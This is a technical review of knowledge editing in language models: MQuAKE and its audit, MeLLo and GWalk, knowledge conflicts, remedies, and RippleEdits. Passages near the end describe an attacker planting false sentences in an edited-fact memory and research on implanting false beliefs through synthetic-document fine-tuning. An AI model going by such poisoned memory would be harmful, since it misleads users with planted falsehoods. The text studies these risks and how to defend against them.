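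But Singh then found that a fixed rule of always using the retrieved edit did just as well. To find out how much any decision rule could gain, Singh ran every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets. The system could recite the stored answer, reason from the retrieved text, or ignore the memory. Choosing the best action for each question in hindsight gave 78.7% accuracy, the same as the fixed rule. Ignoring the memory was never the only action that worked, because every question asked for an edited answer. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half of the questions, choosing in hindsight beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points.

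A classifier's ability to reject edits therefore can't raise its score on such a test, and any mistaken rejection lowers it. MQuAKE's multi-hop questions do test rejection, at the hops that have no edit. INLAY's first multi-hop procedure stopped whenever it found no edit for a hop, and it answered 5.0% of questions, compared with 22.5% for a single-step baseline. After Singh changed it to answer those hops from what the model learned in training, it scored 47.5%.

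### The audit of MQuAKE

In an audit of the benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zhong, Lu and colleagues object to the usual way of scoring it. When researchers put the edits from 100 test cases into memory, they normally test the system on those 100 cases and ignore the other 2,900. A method that applies edits too readily can score well on this test while damaging its answers to everything else.

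MQuAKE's answer key can't be used to score the other cases too, which would be the obvious remedy, because an edit in one case can change the correct answer to another. One case makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, and another asks for the continent of the country where he is a citizen. If only the first case counts as edited, the answer key for the second is still "Asia", but a system that correctly applies the stored edit will answer "North America". With 100 edited cases in memory, such clashes affected 2,013 of the 3,000 cases in the original MQuAKE-CF subset and 1,421 of the 1,868 in MQuAKE-T.

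Edited cases can also invalidate each other's answers. One case changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. Another asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. That case has its own edit, which makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the key gives "Shakespeare". With both edits in memory, the right answer is Tolkien. The number of affected cases rises with the number of edits:

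| Edited cases in memory | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited cases with a wrong answer key | 0 | 14 | 265 | 619 | 998 |

The audit found three further faults:

- In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three phrasings of the question leave out a link in the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions simply ask for Mohler's religion. The researchers found these cases by searching for synonyms of each relation, and since no list of synonyms is complete, the count may be somewhat too high.
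- A few edits contradict each other outright. One case changes the maker of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, and two others change it to Fiat.
- Four cases are exact duplicates of others.

According to the abstract, "up to 33% or 76%" of the questions and answers are corrupted. The 76% figure comes from MQuAKE-T and affects only evaluations that score unedited questions, which hardly anyone had run. The 33% figure refers to the 998 cases in the table, which distorted published results, mainly for memories that held all the edits.

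In September 2024, MQuAKE's creators released the corrected subset used for the MeLLo figures above. It removes the outright contradictions and the clashes between edited cases. But 633 of its questions still omit a link, so in about a fifth of the cases a system has no fair way to reach the expected answer. Scoring the unedited cases also remains unreliable, because with 100 edited cases in memory, 1,643 of the 3,000 cases still clash with the answer key. Researchers still use this version, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

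### Repairing the test by masking edits

Zhong, Lu and colleagues rewrote the questions with a larger model, corrected the contradictory edits and replaced the duplicates. They handle clashes between cases by masking. Before each test question, a program hides any edits from other cases that would change one of the question's hops. For the Housemarque question, it hides the edit about Helsinki's language, so "Shakespeare" is correct again. An n-hop question requires hiding at most n edits, out of possibly thousands.

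Masking is easy with an external memory, because the program can search a slightly different list for each question. A weight editor puts all the edits into one set of weights, so masking would require editing the original model again for every question. For weight editors, the researchers instead selected 6,334 cases with no clashing edits from the full MQuAKE-CF.

The repair also changes what the test measures. In real use, both Helsinki edits would hold at once, and a user would want the answer that follows from both. Masking removes one of them to keep the old answer key, so the repaired benchmark doesn't test how a system handles edits from different sources that affect the same question.

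The researchers measured the effect of each repair by running their own method, GWalk, with Llama-3.1-8B. With all 3,000 cases edited, its score rose from 39.6% before the repairs to 71.5% after them. Masking the clashes between edited cases was enough to reach 71.4%, but that gain looks too large for masking alone, so something else probably changed between the two runs. The gain is about 954 correct cases, and only 998 were affected. To account for it, GWalk would have had to answer at least 95% of the repaired cases correctly, although it had answered at most 59% of the unaffected ones.

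Even so, the faults hid differences between methods. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, MeLLo scored between 14.1% and 14.6% on the original, corrected and remastered versions, while GWalk scored 36.1%, 41.0% and 57.4% respectively.

### GWalk: matching the subject, then the relation

GWalk stores only edits, as MeLLo does, but keeps them as triples in a small knowledge graph instead of turning them into sentences. It answers a question as follows:

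1. Extract the starting subject from the question.
2. Have the model list the relations to follow, in order.
3. Compare the current subject with the subjects in the graph, using vector similarity. If none is similar enough, no edit applies.
4. If one is, compare the current relation with the relations stored for that subject, again with a similarity threshold.
5. Have the model write and answer a subquestion for this subject and relation.
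6. If steps 3 and 4 found a triple, replace the model's answer with the triple's object.
7. Use the answer as the next subject, and repeat from step 3 until no relations remain.

On the WALL-E question, the subject is "WALL-E" and the relations are creator, employer and headquarters. The graph has a "creator" edge from WALL-E to James Watt. Watt appears in the graph only as an object, so GWalk finds no matching subject and uses the model's own answer for his employer. If that answer is the University of Glasgow, the last lookup finds the headquarters edit and returns Beijing. Unlike with MeLLo, the model doesn't have to reject an irrelevant sentence at the second hop.

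Separate comparisons also prevent the error in the Twitter example. The sentence about CBS Corporation resembles the question "Who is Twitter's CEO?" because both concern a chief executive. GWalk requires the subject to match first, so a matching relation can't make up for the wrong company.

GWalk has no self-check, so a triple that passes both thresholds by mistake can replace a correct answer. But the model can't ignore an edit that the program has found. Most of the risk moves from the model's judgement to the thresholds and the model's list of relations, which has to be right and in the right order. Singh's experience with INLAY suggests that a fixed threshold may be hard to set, although INLAY applied its threshold to whole questions rather than to names and relations separately.

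#### Scores on edited and unedited questions

The re-run gave both methods a version of Contriever and scored edited and unedited cases separately. These are the results, in per cent, with 1,000 of the 3,000 cases edited:

| Model | MeLLo, edited | MeLLo, unedited | GWalk, edited | GWalk, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 8.0 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8 | 15.6 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
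| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.9 | 40.9 | 68.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | under 1 | 74.2 | 76.1 |

With all 3,000 cases edited, MeLLo scored between 2% and 23%, and GWalk between 51% and 71%.

MeLLo scores low on unedited questions even when its memory is nearly empty. On Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 40.6% of them correctly when the memory held the edits from a single case, about the same as with 1,000, so a crowded memory isn't the main cause. One stored sentence is enough to give the model an irrelevant fact at every hop. GWalk scored 65.4% in the same setting with almost nothing to retrieve, so much of its lead on unedited questions must come from splitting them better and not distracting the model, rather than from finding edits.

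Small differences between settings mean little in these results. GWalk on Llama-3-8B correctly answered 69.0% of 2,999 unedited questions with one edited case, and 77.1% of 2,900 with 100 edited cases. It got more answers right on the smaller set, though adding irrelevant edits shouldn't improve anything. The gaps between GWalk and MeLLo are far larger, but the experiment doesn't show whether they come from planning the relations in advance, storing triples or overriding the model, because GWalk does all three. The experiment also doesn't test the same models without a memory, which would show directly how much damage each method does.

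#### Methods that fit the benchmark

Zhong, Lu and colleagues warn that some successful methods may score well partly because of peculiarities of MQuAKE. RAE and GLAME, for example, look up facts in Wikidata, which is also the source of the benchmark's chains. PokeMQA trains its classifiers on the 6,218 cases of MQuAKE-CF outside the usual test set. Since the benchmark uses only 37 relations, the training and test questions are very similar. The researchers leave open whether this gives these methods an unfair advantage.

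Their re-run offers some evidence that PokeMQA learned its training cases too closely. On the set of 6,334 cases, with Vicuna-7B and all edits in memory, PokeMQA answered 30.8% of the edited questions in the training part but only 3.3% of those in the test part. The test questions are harder in general, since GWalk, which has no trained parts, also fell from 62.1% to 44.6%. But that probably doesn't fully explain PokeMQA's much steeper drop.

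GWalk does not train on MQuAKE or consult Wikidata, but its design still suits that benchmark. It assumes that every edit is a triple, that every question names its starting subject, and that the answer lies at the end of a single chain. The researchers acknowledge that some facts don't fit into triples and that some questions don't split into separate steps. However, GWalk also beat MeLLo by 5 to 41 points on two-hop questions from RippleEdits, a separate benchmark that tests the consequences of edits.

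No independent test of GWalk seems to have appeared since. Two papers from September 2025, by Liu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, compared their systems with MeLLo and PokeMQA but not with GWalk. Liu and colleagues excluded methods that need fine-tuning or a complete external knowledge base, but GWalk needs neither. They found that MeLLo with Llama-3-8B scored 14% to 37% on their own test set, whereas in the re-run it scored 3% or less on edited questions once memory held 100 or more cases. The explanation given with the re-run is that models with such near-zero scores fail to follow the format of the demonstrations, so the table overstates GWalk's advantage, at least on Llama-3-8B.

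## When the model keeps its trained answer against the retrieved fact

A system can split a question correctly, find the right edit and still give the outdated answer. For example, the retrieved sentence might name James Watt as the creator of WALL-E, when the model learned in training that it was Andrew Stanton. This is a knowledge conflict, in which text in the prompt contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Almost every useful edit causes one, because an edit that matched what the model had already learned would change nothing.

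In MeLLo, the conflict comes up at the self-check, where the model compares the retrieved edit with its tentative answer. The check can go wrong in three ways, shown here with invented examples:

- **The model misses a contradiction.** It reads that James Watt created WALL-E, reasons that a film can have several creators, and keeps "Andrew Stanton".
- **The model finds a contradiction that isn't there.** Its tentative answer for Watt's employer is "University of Glasgow". It then reads the sentence about WALL-E and changes the answer to "Pixar".
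- **The model notes the contradiction and keeps the old answer anyway.** It writes that the retrieved fact names Watt, adds that Stanton made the film, and goes on to look up Stanton's employer.

### Swapped names and altered documents

The early experiments made language models look stubborn. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions with a supporting passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

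$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model still gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute.

Their main model was T5, an older Google model that they fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data but 1.5% on new questions whose answers weren't in that data. On the fine-tuning questions, it rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. The ratio excludes cases where the model gives neither answer, which were common enough that T5 rarely gave the substitute more than half the time.

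A model is more likely to give its old answer when other text in the prompt supports it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) varied how many of the retrieved passages contained the new answer in place of the old one. When half of them did, the model gave the old answer to 45.5% of questions and the new one to 27.5%. When all of them did, it gave the new answer to 68.1% of questions and never gave the old one. An edited-fact memory resembles the second case, since it stores only the new version of each fact.

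Later models, trained to follow instructions, adopt supplied text much more readily. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) paired each of 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses and Olympic records, with a document containing the answer. It then altered the answer in the document by set amounts, for example by multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of times each model adopted the document's answer.

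| Model | Document right, model's own answer wrong | Document wrong, model's own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 |

The second column may be a better guide to edited facts than the first, which looks more reassuring. An edit to a well-known fact contradicts an answer that was right when the model was trained, and the retrieved fact is only one sentence, while much of the training text supports the old answer.

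Whether the model adopted a document's answer also depended on how much that answer differed from its own. GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg from an altered document, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. It accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

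The model's confidence also affected how often it adopted the retrieved answer. Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its own answer when it had no document. For every 10-point increase, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. But that probability reflects how well the training text supported an answer, not whether the answer is still current. A model trained while Keir Starmer was prime minister could be very confident in an answer that is now wrong.

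### When the model answers first

Recent models almost always adopt a sentence that contradicts their trained answer when they see it on its own, but they do so less often when the conversation already includes their answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model first answered without help. In one condition, it then saw the question again with a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". In another, the conversation contained the model's first answer as its previous turn, followed by a message that a new source disagreed, and then the same false sentence.

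These are the percentages of questions on which each model adopted the false sentence. The last column covers the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, best-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 |
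| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 53.8 |

DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in the second condition, so it kept its trained answer less often than its score suggests. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so many of the false sentences contradicted a guess. The last column is therefore the most relevant to edits of well-known facts.

Llama was the only model that often rejected the sentence even when it came alone. Some of the rejected sentences were impossible, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of US senator Rand Paul. MQuAKE's edit about WALL-E's creator is the same kind of anachronism.

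MeLLo has the model write a tentative answer before it receives the edit, the order that lowered adoption here. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a similar effect with advice from another model. A model's confidence score rose by 0.21 when its first answer was visible to it. With that answer hidden, the model changed its answer after opposing advice up to 85% of the time.

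The layout of the conversation may matter as much as the order. When Jeripity Venkata used a single message that only reported the models' earlier answers, GPT-5.5 still adopted the sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. A MeLLo program that pastes the tentative answer into a new user message might therefore lead the model to adopt more edits than one that leaves the answer in the model's own turn. Nobody seems to have tested this with MeLLo, and its demonstrations also show the model how to give up an answer. PokeMQA avoids this problem because its classifiers pick the edit before the model answers.

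### Noticing a contradiction and acting on it

MeLLo requires the model to detect a contradiction and then adopt the edited fact. Current models tend not to do both. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They chose 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that every model could reliably answer, and generated documents that supported a plausible wrong answer. They also used two existing sets of conflicts.

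In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases, except on a set of obviously false claims. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. For every model, responses that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the trained answer. This is a correlation, most likely because models mention the conflict when they are already unlikely to adopt the claim. But it suggests that detecting a conflict won't by itself make a model adopt the edit.

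Gemini and Qwen, one of the open models, sometimes pointed out the conflict and adopted the document's answer anyway. Luo and colleagues count this as a failure because their documents were false, but MeLLo's self-check is designed to produce this behavior.

A written self-check may also omit a conflict that the model detected. For Gemini and the two open models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the explanation given to the user. An operator who reads only the final text could wrongly conclude that the model missed the contradiction.

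A model can fail at simply comparing two statements when one of them is false. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference answer, and compared its judgements with human annotators' on 50 examples. Agreement, scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human and 0.90 between humans. In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged also said yes but repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. MeLLo's self-check carries the same risk, since the model should only compare an edit with its own answer but may start judging which of them is true.

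### Remedies and their costs

#### Telling the model which source to use

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy and can have a very large effect. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 100 questions, each with a false sentence as the document. When instructed to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

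Sun and colleagues found instructions less reliable. They used whole passages instead of single sentences, and some were absurd, such as one attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. Repeating the passage several times made models follow it more but lengthened the prompt.

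MeLLo can't tell the model to use only the retrieved fact, because some hops have no edit. At such a hop, such as Watt's employer, a model that followed this instruction would have to answer from an irrelevant sentence. The instruction is safe only if another component has already determined that the edit applies.

Some in-context editing experiments introduce the edit with words like "Imagine that". The model can then use the new fact without accepting it as true, which should help with implausible edits. But the effect may not last. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) told a model to pretend that a false account was true. The model did well on direct questions, but badly when a further instruction told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The wording is also misleading for a real change of prime minister, because the user wants to know who holds the office, not who would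 hold it in an imagined case.

#### IKE: showing the model when to change its answer

IKE, the method that puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, came from Zheng and colleagues in 2023. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its three kinds of example. Suppose that an example edit moves the Louvre to Rome:

- A **copy** example repeats the edited fact: the Louvre is in the city of Rome.
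- An **update** example rewords it: to visit the Louvre, one travels to Rome.
- A **retain** example gives a similar fact that the edit shouldn't change: the Prado is in Madrid.

The program chooses examples whose vectors are closest to the current edit. MeLLo's demonstrations do a similar job.

As in the earlier test on GPT-J, the examples are much better at getting the model to adopt the edit than at preventing changes to unrelated answers. When the unlearning researchers ran IKE on Llama-2-7B, it scored 99.6% on edited questions and 99.2% on rewordings, but only 64.1% on locality.

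The choice of examples also matters. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a case where IKE's fixed retain examples led to the right answer for the original question but the wrong one for a paraphrase. In another case, IKE failed on both, probably because some of the retain examples were about languages while the question was about a location. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a case where an unbalanced set of examples failed to protect an unrelated fact. In both papers, a trained component chooses the examples, which makes the method more complicated. The examples also take up space in the prompt, and in a system like MeLLo the model would have to process them at every hop.

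#### Changing how the model picks its words

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and changes how the program turns the model's probabilities into text. In context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, the program runs the model with and without the retrieved sentence and favours the tokens that the sentence made more likely:

$$p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

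Here $y$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the question and the answer so far, $c$ is the retrieved sentence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

In an invented example, without the retrieved sentence, the model gives "Andrew" a probability of 0.90 and "James" 0.001. With the sentence, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, so the model would still most likely answer "Andrew". With $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted score is 0.50 × (0.50 / 0.90), or about 0.28, for "Andrew" and 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.001) = 160 for "James", so the program picks "James".

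This takes about twice the computation for each token, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide. It also gives the retrieved sentence more influence, so a wrong retrieval does more damage. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* addresses this risk by using its trained selector to reject irrelevant edits before applying controlled decoding. The paper reports a negligible drop in performance with up to 5,000 edits.

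#### Training the model to follow the prompt

Longpre and colleagues also trained on their altered passages, so that a memorized answer would often be wrong and the model would have to use the passage. The memorization ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on the unaltered versions of those questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, but on new questions it rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

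Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, go further and train a model to accept any fact that appears inside a special tag. They generated false facts and had other models write news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated each fact as true. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, each preceded by its fact in the tag. In some training examples the tag held an unrelated fact, to teach the model to leave such facts out of its answers. A model that uses an edited-fact memory must do the same when the memory returns an irrelevant sentence.

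On direct questions about facts the model hadn't seen in training, the share of responses that relied on the fact in the tag without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. This measure is stricter than an edited-fact memory needs, because it counts a response such as "the provided facts state that..." as a failure. A smaller experiment scored reliance on the fact separately from mention of the prompt. Training on 40 facts raised the share of responses that relied on the fact from 30% to 57%, and the share that did so without citing the prompt from 8% to 32%.

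Training like this requires access to the model's weights, which MeLLo doesn't need. The effect also seems to spread beyond the tag. Sutradhar and Roger decoded hidden states in the model's middle layers and measured how strongly they pointed to words like "false" and "wrong". After training, these signals were weaker even for false statements that appeared in the prompt outside the tag.

### Following the memory and resisting bad input

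Each of these remedies also makes the model more likely to adopt an error. If an operator mistypes a name, or an attacker gets a false sentence into the memory, a model that always follows the memory will use the error as readily as a real correction. A model that relied less on the memory would reject some of these errors, but also some genuine edits.

Wu, Wu and Zou tested a correction that makes a model less likely to follow a retrieved document. It compares the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document, adjusts for the tendency of document-based answers to have higher probabilities, and keeps the one with the higher adjusted probability. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of all cases in which the model wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.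 With an edited-fact memory, wrongly keeping the model's own answer would bring back outdated facts, particularly those the training text supported most strongly.

The two aims aren't completely opposed. In the ClashEval table, Claude Opus and GPT-4o adopted right documents equally often, but Opus adopted wrong ones only about half as often, so some models are better than others at telling good documents from bad. But part of this skill is rejecting wild figures like a tenfold overdose, which a careful attacker would avoid. Luo and colleagues found that models flagged nearly all the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A true but surprising change can also look like a mistake.

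Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve this. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models trusted a source more when its methods sounded rigorous, but impossible statistics made almost no difference to their trust.

A model can't reliably distinguish a planted falsehood from a surprising update by plausibility alone, so it is better to vet edits before they enter the memory. The operator can restrict who may add edits and check the source of each one. The program can then prompt the model to follow the memory and to be cautious with other text, such as web pages. This protects against false edits, but not against true edits retrieved for the wrong question, which a model that follows the memory will also apply.

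### How deeply a model believes a fact in its prompt

A model might repeat an edited fact when asked directly, but stop using it when a user objects or when a task depends on it only indirectly. Slocum and colleagues call this difference "belief depth" and measure it by whether the model uses a fact in related tasks, keeps asserting it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

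They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and compared three ways of implanting them in Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Weight editing.** They split the account of each fact into single-sentence claims and edited them in with AlphaEdit.
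- **Fine-tuning on synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, papers and other texts that assumed the fact was true, mixed with ordinary web text. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The prompted and fine-tuned models mostly used the false temperature in such tasks. Weight editing with AlphaEdit did poorly, but it was at a disadvantage because it is designed for short facts rather than detailed accounts.

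When challenged, the prompted model kept to the false facts much less reliably than the fine-tuned one. The researchers told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false facts, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept to all but the most blatant ones.

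The internal evidence is less clear. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. It classified most facts supplied in the prompt as true, and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, whose training examples included implanted facts, could still identify nearly all the false ones. It missed only the most plausible facts implanted by fine-tuning.

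A retrieved edit is also a fact in the prompt, so it probably has the same weakness: the model uses it when nothing contradicts it, but may drop it when a user objects. It may even be weaker than the prompts in this study, because MeLLo's edits are single plain sentences, and a plain account of the false fact in the system prompt worked less well than the persuasive versions.

But the test differs from a retrieval system in important ways. One of the challenges told the model to ignore what it had been taught, so a prompted model that went back to its trained answer was arguably following the latest instruction. The test also used false facts, whereas real updates often concern events after the model's training ended. In ordinary use, the program can also put the edit into the prompt again with each new question, after any objection from the user. It would have to be designed to do this,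 because a reply like "Are you sure?" names no subject, and a search with those words could return any sentence in the memory.

The good results on related tasks, by contrast, probably overstate how well retrieved edits would work. The system prompt contained the false baking temperature throughout, so the model could use it when estimating a maintenance budget. A retriever would have to find the sentence about baking temperature from a question about repair costs, and the two share hardly any words.

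## Consequences that a chain of lookups does not reach

A cake's baking temperature only loosely affects a bakery's repair budget, but other consequences almost certainly follow from an edit. A system that looks up one fact after another can miss both kinds. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new brother, Prince is also that brother's sibling, but the memory contains only a sentence about Prince's siblings.

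Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences the ripple effect of an edit. They treat what a model knows as a knowledge graph $\mathcal{K}$ of fact triples. The ripple effect of an edit $\delta$ is the set of other triples that the model has to add, change or delete for $\mathcal{K}$ to fit the world after the edit:

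$$\mathcal{R}(\delta) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{add}} \cup \mathcal{R}_{\text{change}} \cup \mathcal{R}_{\text{delete}}$$

If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the Colosseum's country changes too, Rome stops being the capital of Italy, and France gains a city. Cohen and colleagues call the number of affected triples the edit's severity. Moving Rome is a far more severe edit than giving Prince another sibling. Severity depends on the model, because a model that never learned where the Colosseum is has no location to correct.

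*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in a second sense, for the damage that a weight change does to other facts.

### Six tests for one edit

The benchmark RippleEdits tests an edit in six ways. In the researchers' example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince without replacing anyone, because a person can have several siblings.

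| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition from another subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
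| Preservation of other objects | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Unrelated relations | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The two composition tests are short multi-hop chains like those in MQuAKE. In logical generalization, the answer depends instead on a rule about the relation itself.

Cohen and colleagues wrote these rules by hand. For each of 54 relations, they listed the other relations that depend on it and how to work out the new objects. For example, changing someone's mother affects who their siblings, aunts and uncles are. The logical generalization questions use the listed relations, and the questions whose answers should stay the same use the remaining ones. The benchmark has 2,000 real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 false edits about popular ones, with about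 19 to 27 questions per edit. All the questions are within two hops of the edited subject or object.

### The edit in the prompt, with nothing to search for

The researchers compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND with a simple form of in-context editing. In the prompt, the new fact followed the words "Imagine that", and the test question came next. The prompt contained no worked examples, and the model wrote no subquestions.

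This simple method, in-context editing, had the best averages. With LLaMA-7B and the false edits about random entities, it scored 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. Over all three sets, its average lead over ROME was 29 points on LLaMA-7B and more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. But on recent facts with GPT-NeoX, ROME answered 54.3% of the questions that needed a fact about the new object, compared with 29.0% for in-context editing.

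GPT-3, whose weights the researchers couldn't edit, had these in-context scores, in per cent:

| Criterion | Recent facts | Random entities | Popular entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Composition from another subject | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation of other objects | 100 | 100 | 100 |
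| Unrelated relations | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Average | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

On recent facts, GPT-3 always combined the edit with a fact about the new object, but it inferred the edit's logical consequence only a third of the time. Much of this weakness does not show in the average, because two of the six criteria are at 100% in every column.

Many of the failures were refusals to answer, which are usually better for a user than a wrong answer. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49%, with replies like "unknown" or "a mystery", and LLaMA-7B declined 28%. Across all criteria, 71% of LLaMA's failures with in-context editing were refusals and only 11% were the outdated answer. With ROME, 45% of failures were refusals and more than a third were wrong or irrelevant text.

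These figures include no retrieval errors because the researchers put the right edit into every prompt, whereas a system with an edited-fact memory has to find it first. They also counted an edit only if the model could repeat it, and a question only if the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. GPT-3's scores for recent facts therefore cover only 822 of the 2,000 edits and about 55% of their questions. A deployed system would do worse because it would make some retrieval errors and would also have to handle the kinds of edits and questions that were excluded.

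### Newer weight editors on the same questions

Weight editors have improved since 2023, but mostly on the other criteria. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, tested 100 edits about popular entities, one at a time. SUIT is their own editor, which tries to change only the parts of the model's internal vectors that are specific to the edited fact. These are the results in per cent:

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
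|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Composition from another subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation of other objects | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated relations | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

The zeros are consistent with the earlier finding that methods for editing early layers fail when the edited fact is the second hop, as in the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

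Small differences between such scores mean little. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that each method's scores cover only the edits it applied successfully. In the paper's tests, that was between 18 and 99 of 100 edits, depending on the model and method, so the averages came from different sets of questions.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports much higher logical generalization on Llama-3-8B, with 60.5% for AlphaEdit and 72.1% for its own method, JNO. But in this test, a program used logical rules to derive related facts from each edit, and every editor wrote those facts into the weights too. The editors had probably received many of the answers in advance. The paper also reports that, on average across five older methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed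 took their new value, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost.

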